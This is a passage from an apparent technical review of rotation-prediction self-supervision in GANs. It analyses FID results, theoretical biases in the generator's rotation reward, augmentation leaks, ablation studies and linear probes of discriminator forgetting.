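The standard deviations are small, between 0.02 and 0.19, but they may reflect repeated sampling from one trained model rather than repeated training. If so, the smaller differences could be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, even the direction of the difference is uncertain, because the Kernel Inception Distance was slightly worse with rotation prediction (0.0161 against 0.0156). This is a related score whose estimate does not depend on sample size the way FID's does.

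The bedroom result is the outlier, and a weak baseline explains much of it. Chen and colleagues' SNGAN had scored 16.02 on bedrooms with fewer images, which tends to raise FID, so a score of 25.87 suggests that this SNGAN trained badly. Almost any reasonable method could look good against that score, and other changes helped about as much. InfoMax-GAN got 12.13 in the same comparison, and SSD-GAN's large gain on bedrooms also started from an SNGAN score of 25.87.

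Lee and Town got the same result on faces as Chen and colleagues, who suggest that face photographs are too similar and that the discriminator learns little from their orientation. This is plausible, because both datasets centre and align the faces, and a network could recognise the angle from the position of the eyes alone. But bedroom photographs also belong to one category, and rotation prediction helped there. The results on faces are also mixed, since SS-GAN did better than SNGAN on CelebA in the filtering experiments of Li, Xia and colleagues.

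### Rotation prediction in newer GANs

By 2021, researchers mostly used rotation prediction as a baseline for their own methods. Hou and colleagues added it to a BigGAN trained without class labels and calculated FID from 50,000 images. FID fell from 10.83 to 7.52 on CIFAR-10, from 20.15 to 16.84 on STL-10 and from 31.01 to 30.09 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They were proposing a competing method, so they had no reason to exaggerate the benefit of rotation prediction.

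The 31% gain on CIFAR-10 is the largest among the comparisons whose baseline seems to have trained normally. This result calls for some caution because Hou and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, and BigGAN without labels can be erratic. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) found that about half of their own runs with such a model failed to converge. The Inception Score on CIFAR-10 also got slightly worse with rotation prediction, from 8.42 to 8.29, even though FID improved a lot.

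The gains from rotation prediction on different datasets do not fit the forgetting account very well. Chen and colleagues expect forgetting to do the most damage when the data are diverse and complex, so rotation prediction should help most there. But in Lee and Town's comparison it lowered FID by 13% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and by 2% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. In the BigGAN experiments the reductions were 31% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on Tiny-ImageNet. The 16% reduction on full-size ImageNet fits the account better, though that baseline often diverged. Perhaps harder datasets also require features that rotation prediction does not teach, or perhaps the gain has little to do with forgetting.

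Karras and colleagues tested rotation prediction in GANs with few training images, where the discriminator memorises the images and its feedback to the generator becomes useless. They trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of a face dataset and compared several remedies, including rotation prediction, with their own, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA). ADA applies random changes to every image before it reaches the discriminator, and adjusts how often it does so according to the degree of overfitting. Although they put considerable effort into tuning the alternatives, ADA gave significantly better results than all of them over three runs each. The CelebA results suggest that aligned faces are an unfavourable test for rotation prediction. *Data-Efficient Instance Generation from Instance Discrimination* (2021) also compares rotation prediction with other methods on these faces, and its own method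 lowered FID from ADA's 15.60 to 11.92 with 2,000 training images.

Changes in architecture have affected the scores more than rotation prediction did. On CIFAR-10 without labels, using 50,000 generated images for each score, Lee and Town's SS-GAN scored 14.65. Karras and colleagues' StyleGAN2 scored 8.32 with neither rotation prediction nor augmentation, 5.33 with ADA, and 2.92 after they also tuned the network for CIFAR-10.

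## Theory: what the rotation task rewards the generator for

In SS-GAN, the discriminator learns to predict the rotation angles of real images, which is meant to prevent forgetting. The generator also gets a reward, weighted by $\alpha$, when the discriminator correctly predicts the rotation angles of generated images. That reward needs a separate justification, because the generator is supposed to reproduce the whole distribution of real images. Tran and colleagues showed that the reward favours images whose orientation is obvious, whether or not they represent the data well.

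### The best possible rotation classifier

Let $y$ be a picture that has already been turned, and let $p^r_{\text{data}}(y)$ be its probability density among real images turned by the angle $r$. The four angles are equally common in training, so the rotation head's average log score is

$$\int \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r} p^r_{\text{data}}(y)\,\log Q(r\mid y)\,dy$$

As with the optimal discriminator, one can maximise this separately for each picture, but now the four probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, a small increase in any of them brings the same gain, so $p^r_{\text{data}}(y)/Q(r\mid y)$ has the same value for every angle. This gives

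$$Q^*(r\mid y)=\frac{p^r_{\text{data}}(y)}{\sum_{s}p^s_{\text{data}}(y)}$$

Suppose the same picture of an upside-down horse appears 100 times. In 99 cases it is an upright photograph rotated by 180 degrees, and in the other it is an unrotated photograph of a horse on its back. The best classifier then gives the 180-degree rotation a probability of 0.99.

Tran and colleagues' Theorem 1 substitutes this classifier into the generator's reward. The result simplifies further, because a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees only rearranges pixels, so $p^r_{\text{data}}(x^r)=p_{\text{data}}(x)$. The generator maximises

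$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[S(x)],\qquad S(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{\sum_{s}p_{\text{data}}(x^s)}$$

The score $S(x)$ compares how common an image is in its given orientation with how common it is in all four orientations combined. It is 0 if the image never occurs in the other three orientations, and $\log\frac14\approx-1.386$ if all four are equally common.

Each image has a fixed score, however often the generator produces it, so the reward is highest when the generator makes only the best-scoring images. Repeating them does not lower the reward. A very rare image can score as well as a common one, because $S(x)$ depends only on a ratio.

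### An example with two kinds of image

Suppose half the real images show horses standing in a field, which have an unmistakable orientation and score 0. The other half show round plates photographed from above, which look alike at every rotation and score $-1.386$. A generator that reproduces the data faithfully averages $-0.693$, but it could raise its average to 0, the maximum, by never producing plates.

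Tran and colleagues illustrated this with CIFAR-10. They trained a rotation classifier on the training images, then used the full test set to stand in for a good generator and the test images of a single class to stand in for a collapsed one. The classifier's loss was lower on the horse images alone than on the full test set.

The test set has the same number of images from each class, so its loss is the average of the ten class losses. At least one class was almost certain to have a lower loss than the full test set, because the only exception is when all ten losses are equal. The test illustrates the theorem, but it doesn't show that a generator trained with this reward would collapse to horses.

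Chen and colleagues trained the rotation head only on real images so that it could not learn an artificial cue from the generator's output. The generator can still overproduce the kinds of image in the real data whose rotation is easiest to identify.

### How much the full loss is biased

The generator also has to fool the discriminator, which penalises it for leaving out plates. With the original logistic value function $V$ and an optimal discriminator, dropping all the plates raises $V$ by 0.43. At $\alpha=0.2$, it improves the rotation term by only $0.2\times0.693\approx0.14$, so a complete collapse increases the generator's total loss.

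A partial shift does. If a share $q$ of the generated images are horses, the loss is lowest where the rise in $V$ from one more horse equals the gain in the rotation term:

$$\log\frac{q}{\tfrac12+q}-\log\frac{1-q}{\tfrac32-q}=1.386\,\alpha$$

The solution is $q\approx0.63$ for $\alpha=0.2$ and $q\approx0.90$ for $\alpha=1$, whereas the correct share is 0.5. The reward therefore makes the generator produce too many horses, though it still produces some plates.

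The result is different for the hinge loss, which SS-GAN's experiments use. When the generator makes equal numbers of horses and plates, any discriminator output between $-1$ and $+1$ is optimal for both. An optimal discriminator can therefore score plates 0.28 higher than horses, which cancels the rotation reward at $\alpha=0.2$. In this example, the correct share of 0.5 is an equilibrium despite the biased reward. The bias in the rotation term therefore does not necessarily carry over to the full game, although networks that train in alternating steps may never settle at this equilibrium.

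Chen and colleagues could also reply to the theorem that they never promised convergence. Their original paper states that the generator is not guaranteed to reach the real distribution when $\alpha>0$, and that reducing $\alpha$ to zero during training would restore the guarantee, but they kept $\alpha$ at 0.2 in their main experiments. Reducing it gradually seems sensible, since the extra guidance from the rotation task is most useful while the generated images are poor, and the bias matters most once they are nearly right. The discriminator could keep its own rotation task throughout. Theorem 1 concerns only the generator's reward, so it doesn't count against using rotation prediction to prevent forgetting.

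### An extra class for generated images

Tran and colleagues proposed a different rotation task, SSGAN-MS, that makes the two networks compete. Its classifier $C$ has five classes: the four angles for real images, and one class for generated images at any angle. A separate output still makes the ordinary real-or-generated judgement. The generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log C(r\mid x^r)-\log C(\text{generated}\mid x^r)\big]$$

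so it gains when the classifier takes its turned images for real ones and predicts their angles correctly.

To analyse this, write $\bar p_{\text{data}}$ and $\bar p_g$ for the distributions of real and generated images after a random rotation. For the optimal classifier,

$$\frac{C^*(r\mid y)}{C^*(\text{generated}\mid y)}=\frac{\bar p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\bar p_g(y)}\;Q^*(r\mid y)$$

Taking the logarithm and averaging over generated images splits the objective into two parts. The generator minimises

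$$\text{KL}(\bar p_g\,\|\,\bar p_{\text{data}})-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}[S(x)]$$

Here $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log(p(x)/q(x))]$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The first part of Tran and colleagues' Theorem 2 compares real and generated images at each angle separately, which amounts to comparing $p_g$ with $p_{\text{data}}$ directly. In 2021, Hou and colleagues found that the proof wrongly equates the density ratio at one angle with the ratio for all four angles mixed together, and they derived a corrected term. The corrected term is weaker because two different sets of images can become identical after random rotation.

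Hou and colleagues also point out that the old reward, $S(x)$, is still there. It also appears in Tran and colleagues' own theorem, so the bias does not depend on the correction. In the example, a faithful generator and one that makes only horses both get a loss of 0.693 on this task. The minimum is 0.470, for a generator that makes 80% horses. The SS-GAN reward by itself favours 100% horses, so the new task reduces the bias.

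When Tran and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with SSGAN-MS, the full test set had a lower loss than any single class. This is an improvement, but the test covered only complete collapse to a single class, so it could not reveal a partial skew like the one towards 80% horses.

In their Dist-GAN experiments, they trained the generator on a modified loss, the absolute difference between the average task scores of generated and real images. They note that a faithful generator reduces this loss to zero, its minimum. In the example, however, a generator that makes 80% horses also reduces it to zero.

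### How rotations leak into generated images

An augmentation leak occurs when a transformation meant only for training appears in the generated images. Suppose a program rotates each real and generated image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, with equal probability, and the discriminator only has to separate real from generated. If the generator produces perfect photographs that all lie on their side, a quarter of the real images and a quarter of the generated ones end up in each orientation. Even an optimal discriminator cannot tell the two sets apart, so training does not push the generator to turn its images upright.

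Any mixture of orientations would do equally well. Hou and colleagues prove this (Theorem 4) for any set of equally likely transformations that forms a group, meaning roughly that combining or undoing them never leads outside the set. They conclude that the generator has zero probability of learning the real distribution, which goes further than the proof. The proof shows that infinitely many mixtures are optimal, so upright images give the generator no lower loss than rotated ones. The zero probability comes from treating training as a random draw from those mixtures.

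The leak occurs in practice, though. On CelebA, Hou and colleagues' GAN generated rotated faces when trained with random rotations but no angle labels. Karras and colleagues had published the same theoretical argument in 2020 and
 proposed leaving some images unrotated as a simple remedy. Applying a random rotation with probability 0.8 leaves 40% of the real images upright and puts 20% in each of the other three orientations. If the generator made images turned by 90 degrees, 40% of them would be in that orientation after the same step, compared with 20% of the real images, and the discriminator can detect that difference.

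In theory, the generator can learn the correct orientation as long as the probability of rotating an image is below 1. In Karras and colleagues' experiments, the generated images always had the correct orientation when that probability was below about 0.85. Just above that, the generator sometimes started with a wrong orientation and only partly corrected it.

SS-GAN avoids this leak because its real-or-generated head scores only unrotated images. In SSGAN-MS, the divergence between the distributions of randomly rotated real and generated images does not penalise sideways images, but $S(x)$ is very low for a sideways horse, and the ordinary real-or-generated output also penalises it.

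### Predicting the angle and the source together

GANs with human labels can have a reward bias similar to SS-GAN's. AC-GAN rewards the generator for images that an auxiliary classifier assigns to the requested class. *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (2019) proves that this can confine the generated images of each class to the region where the classifier recognises that class, so they vary too little.

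*Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (2021) explains that training the classifier on generated images as well does not solve the problem. If the generator already matches the data, adding its images does not change the best classifier, which still rewards easily classified images. To solve it, the classifier also has to distinguish real images from generated ones.

Hou and colleagues build this into SSGAN-LA. Its single discriminator sorts turned images into eight classes, each of which pairs an angle with "real" or "generated" (or $2K$ classes for $K$ transformations). It has no separate real-or-generated head, so there is no $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to tune. With $p_g^r$ defined like $p^r_{\text{data}}$, the optimal discriminator is

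$$D^*(r,\text{real}\mid y)=\frac{p^r_{\text{data}}(y)}{\sum_s\big(p^s_{\text{data}}(y)+p^s_g(y)\big)}$$

and $D^*(r,\text{generated}\mid y)$ has $p^r_g(y)$ on top instead. The generator maximises the average of $\log D(r,\text{real}\mid x^r)-\log D(r,\text{generated}\mid x^r)$. The two denominators cancel in this difference, which leaves $\log\big(p^r_{\text{data}}(x^r)/p^r_g(x^r)\big)$. The generator therefore minimises

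$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_r\text{KL}(p_g^r\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}^r)=\text{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$$

The equality holds because rotating both sets of images by the same angle doesn't change the divergence between them. The minimum is zero, and the generator reaches it only by matching the real distribution.

In the horses-and-plates example, suppose the generator is already faithful. For a rotated horse, the discriminator gives a probability of 1/2 to "real" at the correct angle and 1/2 to "generated" at that angle. For a plate, it gives 1/8 to each of these labels. The two log probabilities cancel in both cases, so neither kind of image has an advantage. If the reward included only the "real" term, horses would score $\log\frac12$ and plates $\log\frac18$, and the earlier difference of 1.386 would return. Hou and colleagues therefore call the generator's loss the key to their theorem, since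 others had already used such combined labels in discriminators.

The angle labels also keep rotations from leaking into the generator's images. If the generator makes a sideways horse and the program doesn't rotate it, its label is "0 degrees, generated". No unrotated real photograph shows a horse sideways, so the discriminator can reject the image. In Hou and colleagues' CelebA experiment, SSGAN-LA produced upright faces.

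The guarantee applies to the minimum, but the generator can be far from it during training. $\text{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$ is often called the reverse divergence because it averages over generated images instead of real ones. It penalizes missing variety lightly. A generator that drops every plate gets a loss of only $\log2\approx0.69$, while one that sometimes makes images that never occur in the data gets an infinite loss.

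### A test with shifted numbers

Hou and colleagues tested all three methods on data simple enough to plot. The real data were single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The four transformations added 0, 2, 4 or 6, and the classifier had to identify the shift. The networks had hidden layers of only 10 units.

The generator scores higher under the optimal classifier when it produces numbers near 0. An unshifted generated 1, for instance, is ambiguous because it could equally well be a real $-1$ shifted by 2. Averaged over the four shifts, the log score is about $-0.18$ for a generated 0 and $-0.53$ for a generated 1, so the reward favours a narrower distribution than the real one.

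In the experiment, SS-GAN learned a biased distribution. SSGAN-MS was slightly less biased, and SSGAN-LA closely matched the real data. This is good evidence that the bias can affect trained networks as well as ideal classifiers, even with SS-GAN's full loss. However, Hou and colleagues deliberately chose shifts that overlap a good deal. Most photographs have a fairly clear orientation, so the bias may be much smaller for images.

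### What the proofs assume

All these theorems assume networks of unlimited capacity and a classifier that is optimal for the current generator. In SS-GAN and SSGAN-MS, the rotation and real-or-generated outputs share nearly all their layers, so training one changes the other, and neither is guaranteed to be optimal. Hou and colleagues trained SSGAN-LA's discriminator for four steps per generator step to bring it closer to the optimum. Their proof uses log probabilities, but they trained SSGAN-LA on images with a multi-class hinge loss, so the proof does not strictly cover the version they tested.

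A later GAN from the same group, which predicts continuous changes such as shifts in colour or position, also has a gap between theorem and method. In *Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, Hou, Cao and colleagues (2022) prove that its generator learns the real distribution if the prediction targets are constant. In the method they use, the targets vary with each change, and a version with constant targets had a worse FID. They acknowledge that their method breaks the assumption and add that this is not rare, since even the original GAN analysis covers a different generator loss from the one used in practice.

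## Ablations: which part of the method improves the images

Unlike an ordinary GAN, SS-GAN gives the discriminator an extra task, adds a term to the generator's loss, and runs rotated images through the discriminator, which may act as additional training data. Its training also fails less often, which lowers the average FID even if the successful runs produce no better images.

An ablation study removes or changes one component at a time to see which ones matter. In the studies by Tran and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, the discriminator's task usually accounts for most of SS-GAN's gain, and the generator's term adds little. But on CIFAR-10, a discriminator that never predicted an angle did almost as well as SS-GAN.

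### The generator's rotation term

Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the generator's rotation reward but keeps the discriminator's task. Chen and colleagues did not report results for this version. Tran and colleagues searched over both weights with Dist-GAN, and for the original rotation task $\alpha=0$ was best in every comparison. The comparisons covered two network architectures on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and two small networks on Stacked MNIST. The Dist-GAN gains from rotation prediction therefore come from the discriminator's task alone. In a separate sweep with a small DCGAN on CIFAR-10, a positive $\alpha$ gave better images than no rotation task but worse ones than $\alpha=0$, and a value of 0.3 seriously degraded the images.

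Hou and colleagues ran the same test on BigGAN without class labels, with $\beta=1$, and found that a small generator term helped:

| FID | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation task | 10.83 | 20.15 | 31.01 |
| Rotation task, $\alpha=0$ | 8.07 | 18.04 | 30.69 |
| Rotation task, recommended $\alpha$ | 7.52 | 16.84 | 30.09 |
| Rotation task, $\alpha=1$ | 8.54 | 18.88 | 30.27 |

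The discriminator's task alone gave 2.76 of the 3.31 points gained on CIFAR-10 and 2.11 of the 3.31 on STL-10. On Tiny-ImageNet it gave only 0.32 of 0.92, but differences this small may be noise, and adding the generator's term worsened the Inception Score there. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, $\alpha=1$ was worse than $\alpha=0$, as one would expect if the reward is biased towards images with an obvious orientation.

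The two groups may disagree because Dist-GAN has an unusual generator loss. Its generator minimises the absolute difference between the discriminator's average scores for real and generated images. That difference is zero once the averages match, but the rotation reward can keep pulling the generator away from that point. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019) suggest this explanation in *An Improved Self-supervised GAN via Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of the same work, after finding that SS-GAN's generator term made Dist-GAN diverge. With Chen and colleagues' published code, which has an ordinary generator loss, Tran and colleagues got similar FIDs at $\alpha=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.2$, and a worse one at 0.5. At its recommended strength, the generator term probably makes only a small difference in most GANs.

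### The weight on the discriminator's task

Tran and colleagues varied the discriminator's weight $\beta$ with $\alpha$ fixed at zero, training Dist-GAN with the small DCGAN networks on CIFAR-10. Setting $\beta=1$ improved FID considerably, and larger values did not improve it further. At $\beta=7$ the generator collapsed and FID rose above 100.

In the collapsed run, the discriminator's real-or-generated loss barely changed for about the first 10,000 iterations. Tran and colleagues explain that the rotation loss dominated the discriminator's updates, so the discriminator learned to separate real from generated images too slowly to keep up with the generator. The discriminator's features were only slightly worse than in the successful runs, so good features are not enough to guide a generator.

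In the earlier version of the work, Tran and colleagues removed the real-or-generated task and kept only a rotation task with an extra class for generated images, and the model collapsed within the first iterations. They also found that the best $\beta$ depended on the network: 1.0 for DCGAN, 0.5 for SNGAN's plain convolutional network and 0.1 for a ResNet. They suggest that a more powerful discriminator can learn good features from the real-or-generated task and so needs less help from rotation prediction. If so, rotation prediction partly makes up for a weak discriminator, which is a different benefit from preventing forgetting. The evidence comes from only three networks, which differ in more than their power.

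### Adding a class for generated images

Tran and colleagues compared SSGAN-MS, whose rotation classifier has an extra class for generated images, with the original task in Dist-GAN:

| FID | Dist-GAN | With original rotation task | With SSGAN-MS task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain network | 22.95 | 21.40 | 18.88 |
| STL-10, plain network | 36.19 | 29.79 | 27.95 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 17.61 | 14.97 | 13.90 |
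| STL-10, ResNet | 28.50 | 27.98 | 27.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | – | 21.02 | 19.74 |
| ImageNet at 32 pixels, ResNet | – | 17.1 | 12.3 |

The SSGAN-MS task did better in every row. Its largest gain, on ImageNet, came partly from more stable training. The original task reached its best score there, 17.1, before a late collapse, whereas the SSGAN-MS model was at its best when training ended. Tran and colleagues reused the weights they had chosen on CIFAR-10, and a different weight might have prevented the collapse.

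The last column adds both a class for generated images and a rotation term for the generator. The middle column has no such term because $\alpha=0$ was best for the original task. Either change, or both, could explain the gain. Tran and colleagues tested an intermediate version in their earlier work with DCGAN on CIFAR-10. They kept the four-class task and trained the generator to make the rotation loss on its images match the loss on real images. This gave a better FID than training only the discriminator on the task, and adding the class for generated images improved it again. Both changes therefore seem to help, at least with that small network.

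On Stacked MNIST, Tran and colleagues counted how many of the 1,000 digit combinations the generator produced, averaging over eight runs trained from scratch:

| Combinations covered | Dist-GAN | With original rotation task | With SSGAN-MS task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 859.5 ± 68.7 | 906.8 ± 26.2 | 926.8 ± 32.7 |
| Larger network | 917.9 ± 69.6 | 957.5 ± 31.2 | 976.0 ± 10.0 |

SSGAN-MS covered about 20 more combinations than the original task with each network. These differences are only about 1.4 and 1.6 times their standard errors, so neither is convincing alone, though they agree in direction. They also fit the theory that SSGAN-MS rewards the generator less for dropping some kinds of image.

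### Rotated images without angle prediction

SS-GAN might improve simply because its discriminator processes more varied images. To test this, Hou and colleagues trained two GANs on rotated images without having the discriminator predict the angle.

The first uses rotation only as augmentation. Hou and colleagues left images upright more often than they turned them, to prevent leaks.

The second has four real-or-generated heads, one for each angle, and they share all the earlier layers. An image turned by 90 degrees goes to the 90-degree head, which compares it only with other images turned by 90 degrees. The program uses the angle to choose a head, so the network never has to predict the angle. This design also prevents leaks.

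All the models in the next table use the same BigGAN generator, and their discriminators differ only in the output layer.

| FID | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 10.83 | 20.15 | 31.01 |
| Rotation as augmentation only | 10.01 | 16.42 | 52.54 |
| Separate heads per rotation | 7.80 | 16.16 | 39.57 |
| SS-GAN | 7.52 | 16.84 | 30.09 |
| SSGAN-MS | 7.08 | 16.46 | 25.76 |
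| SSGAN-LA | 5.87 | 14.58 | 23.69 |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of adding rotated images to the data. The rotated images improved results slightly on CIFAR-10 and considerably on STL-10, but made them much worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Using separate heads adds the rotation angle as an input. On CIFAR-10, the separate heads came within 0.28 points of SS-GAN and achieved 92% of its improvement over the ordinary GAN. On STL-10, they did slightly better than SS-GAN. A GAN can therefore get most of SS-GAN's benefit on these two datasets without a self-supervised task, which weakens the claim that the benefit comes from a stationary prediction task.

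However, the comparison is not quite fair to SS-GAN, because the separate-heads model trained on all four rotations of every image, while SS-GAN rotates only a quarter of each batch. When Hou and colleagues gave the separate-heads model the same share of rotated images as SS-GAN, its FID rose to 10.05 on CIFAR-10 and to 21.68 on STL-10, where it did worse than the ordinary GAN. With equal amounts of rotated data, angle prediction was clearly better than separate heads.

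SSGAN-LA and the separate-heads model are a closer match, because both trained on every rotation of every image and both in theory have the real distribution as their optimum. SSGAN-LA's discriminator has to predict the angle as part of its task, whereas the separate-heads model is given it. The FID difference was 1.93 points on CIFAR-10, 1.58 on STL-10 and 15.88 on Tiny-ImageNet. Hou and colleagues argue that separate heads push the shared layers to ignore orientation and so discard useful information. The Tiny-ImageNet result is the best evidence in these experiments that angle labels add something beyond the effect of the rotated images.

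But SSGAN-LA also had four discriminator steps for each generator step. In the experiment with fewer rotated images, every model had two. Hou and colleagues included a variant of SSGAN-LA in that experiment that also keeps an ordinary real-or-generated head, and it scored 6.64 on CIFAR-10, 15.91 on STL-10 and 24.23 on Tiny-ImageNet. The Tiny-ImageNet score was still far better than the 50.14 for separate heads under the same conditions, so the extra steps do not explain that difference. They may explain some of SSGAN-LA's lead over SS-GAN, which shrank from 1.65 points to 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.26 to 0.93 on STL-10. The added head and the smaller share of rotated images could also have reduced the lead.

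### Results with limited data

Hou and colleagues also added SSGAN-LA to a BigGAN that already used DiffAugment. DiffAugment randomly changes the colours of real and generated images, shifts them and blanks out patches before they reach the discriminator. They trained on either the full set of images or a random subset, and calculated each FID using 10,000 images.

| FID | DiffAugment | With SSGAN-LA |
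|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all images | 8.70 | 8.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 14.04 | 11.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 22.40 | 15.08 |
| CIFAR-100, all images | 12.00 | 9.77 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 22.14 | 15.91 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 33.70 | 23.17 |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 grew from 7% with all the images to 33% with a tenth of them. Hou and colleagues suggest that a harder classification task makes it more difficult for the discriminator to memorise so few images. That benefit is plausible, but reducing memorisation is different from preventing forgetting. The comparison also doesn't show whether the angle labels or the rotated images helped, because the DiffAugment baseline had no rotated images.

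A later experiment separates the effect of labels from that of augmentation more cleanly, although it does not use rotation. In the augmentation-aware GAN of Hou and colleagues, the discriminator compares an augmented image with its original and predicts the settings that DiffAugment used, such as how far it shifted the image. These settings are given a plus sign for real images and a minus sign for generated ones. The baseline receives the same augmented images, so the method adds no new kind of augmentation. As a control, Hou and colleagues replaced all the settings with the constant 1, which left the added output with nothing to learn about augmentation and made it a second judgement of whether an image is real or generated.

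| FID | DiffAugment, rerun | Constant labels | True settings as labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all images | 8.48 | 8.01 | 7.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 20.60 | 17.66 | 15.68 |
| CIFAR-100, all images | 11.49 | 12.02 | 9.88 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 34.92 | 22.84 | 21.30 |

With a tenth of the data, constant labels gave 60% of the full method's gain on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. Most of the gain in these two cases therefore comes from something other than self-supervision. Hou and colleagues suggest the paired images or the squared-error loss. With all of CIFAR-100, however, constant labels made FID slightly worse, and only the true settings improved it.

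They also removed the generator's term from this method. Without it, FID with all of CIFAR-10 was 8.90, worse than the baseline's 8.48, so the whole gain depended on that term. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the discriminator's task alone lowered FID from 34.92 to 25.77, and adding the generator's term lowered it to 21.30. The finding that the generator's term adds little may therefore be specific to SS-GAN's version, which does not compare real images with generated ones.

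### Tuning, checkpoints and repeated runs

Many of these differences are one or two FID points, and choices made during the experiments can change FID by that much. Tran and colleagues searched extensively for the best weights for both tasks, which is fairer than tuning only their own. They then measured FID every 10,000 iterations for 300,000 iterations and reported the best score, so each run had up to 30 chances to get a low score. If the scores varied independently around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest of 30 would be about 0.6 below that average. The real effect is probably smaller because consecutive checkpoints resemble each other, but reporting the lowest score still favours whichever method's scores fluctuate more.

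Tran and colleagues also described their scores differently in the two versions of their work. They first said the scores in their comparison came mostly from the last iteration, and later said they were the best during training, yet the scores for the original rotation task are identical in both versions. Their own method improved. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, it scored 14.75 in the earlier version and 13.90 in the later one, against 14.97 for the original task. On STL-10, the earlier version of the method scored 28.24, slightly worse than the original task's 27.98. One of the changes to the method was to rotate the generated images when training the classifier, which had been harmful in the earlier experiments.

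A conference reviewer of the paper by Tran and colleagues wrote that it was hard to tell whether the improvement came from the new task or from better tuning and engineering. The reviewer also found the experiments difficult to assess because the paper did not reproduce SS-GAN's published score.

Hou and colleagues had no reason to favour SSGAN-MS, so their experiments provide a partial check on Tran and colleagues' results. In their comparison, SSGAN-MS beat SS-GAN by 6% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on STL-10. The margins in Tran and colleagues' ResNet experiments were 7% and 3%. A small advantage for SSGAN-MS is fairly credible because competing groups found similar margins.

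SSGAN-LA's lead is less certain because the group that proposed it ran these comparisons and didn't report how much scores vary between training runs. They chose the weights for SS-GAN and SSGAN-MS from only two values, 0.2 and 1.0. Their main table also seems to understate SSGAN-MS's performance on CIFAR-10. It lists a score of 7.08, but their sweep of the generator's weight includes a score of 6.81 at $\alpha=1$, only 0.17 worse than the 6.64 of the SSGAN-LA variant with two discriminator steps.

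In the same sweep, SSGAN-MS scored 25.76 on Tiny-ImageNet with its generator term and 99.74 without it. The second run probably collapsed, because SS-GAN without a generator term scored 30.69 on the same dataset. Without repeated runs, one cannot tell whether removing the term caused the collapse, so the 74-point difference may not reflect the term's effect.

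## Linear probes: what discriminators know during training

The ablations measure how each change affects the generator's images. Linear probes test the discriminator itself, by measuring how well a simple classifier trained on its features can classify real images. They provide the most direct evidence that discriminators lose information during training, but the largest reported loss comes from runs in which training had collapsed.

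### How the probes work

Chen and colleagues probed their discriminators every 100,000 steps on ImageNet and every 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10. Each time, they froze the discriminator and recorded the output of each residual block, a group of layers that adds its input to its output. The ImageNet discriminator has six blocks and the CIFAR-10 one has four. They trained a separate logistic regression on each block's output to predict the image's class, going through the labelled training images 50 times, and measured its accuracy on held-out images. Random guessing would be 0.1% accurate on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 10% accurate on CIFAR-10. They averaged the results over three training runs of each model.

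*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines forgetting in these terms. If $f_t$ stands for the frozen features at step $t$, and $A(f_t)$ for the held-out accuracy of the best linear classifier on them, the forgetting between step $a$ and a later step $b$ is

$$A(f_a)-A(f_b)$$

Each checkpoint gets a new classifier, so a change that only rearranges the features does not count as forgetting. This matters because a network's output can change far more than its features. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines methods for making a trained classifier forget one class. Several methods reduced the classifier's accuracy on that class to zero, but a new linear classifier could still recognise the class from the features.

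### ImageNet: a decline during collapse

On ImageNet, the plain GAN's accuracy in the last block rose for about 500,000 steps and then fell, while SS-GAN's did not. The table shows the accuracies after a million steps. The values for the surviving run were calculated from the mean and standard deviation.

| Block | Plain GAN | Plain GAN, surviving run | Label-conditioned GAN | Rotation task only | SS-GAN |
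|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 7.4% ± 7.4 | – | 15.6% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 6.3% ± 10.3 | about 18% | 18.7% | 13.4% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 7.3% ± 12.4 | about 22% | 21.7% | 15.8% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 8.3% ± 14.2 | about 25% | 27.2% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| 4 | 7.7% ± 13.2 | about 23% | 25.3% | 19.6% | 35.8% |
| 5 (last) | 7.4% ± 12.6 | about 22% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 38.3% |

The plain GAN's mean accuracies don't show how much its runs differed. If three accuracies average 7.4%, their standard deviation is at most 12.8 points, reached when two are zero and the third is 22.2%. The reported value is 12.6, so two of the three runs must have been close to guessing and the third at about 22%. The same reasoning works for blocks 1 to 4, but several combinations fit the figures for block 0.

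In the last block, the plain GAN run that had not collapsed scored 22%, compared with 38.3% for SS-GAN. This 16-point gap is still large, but it is only about half of the 31-point gap between the means. In blocks 1 to 3, the same run was within three points of the label-conditioned GAN.

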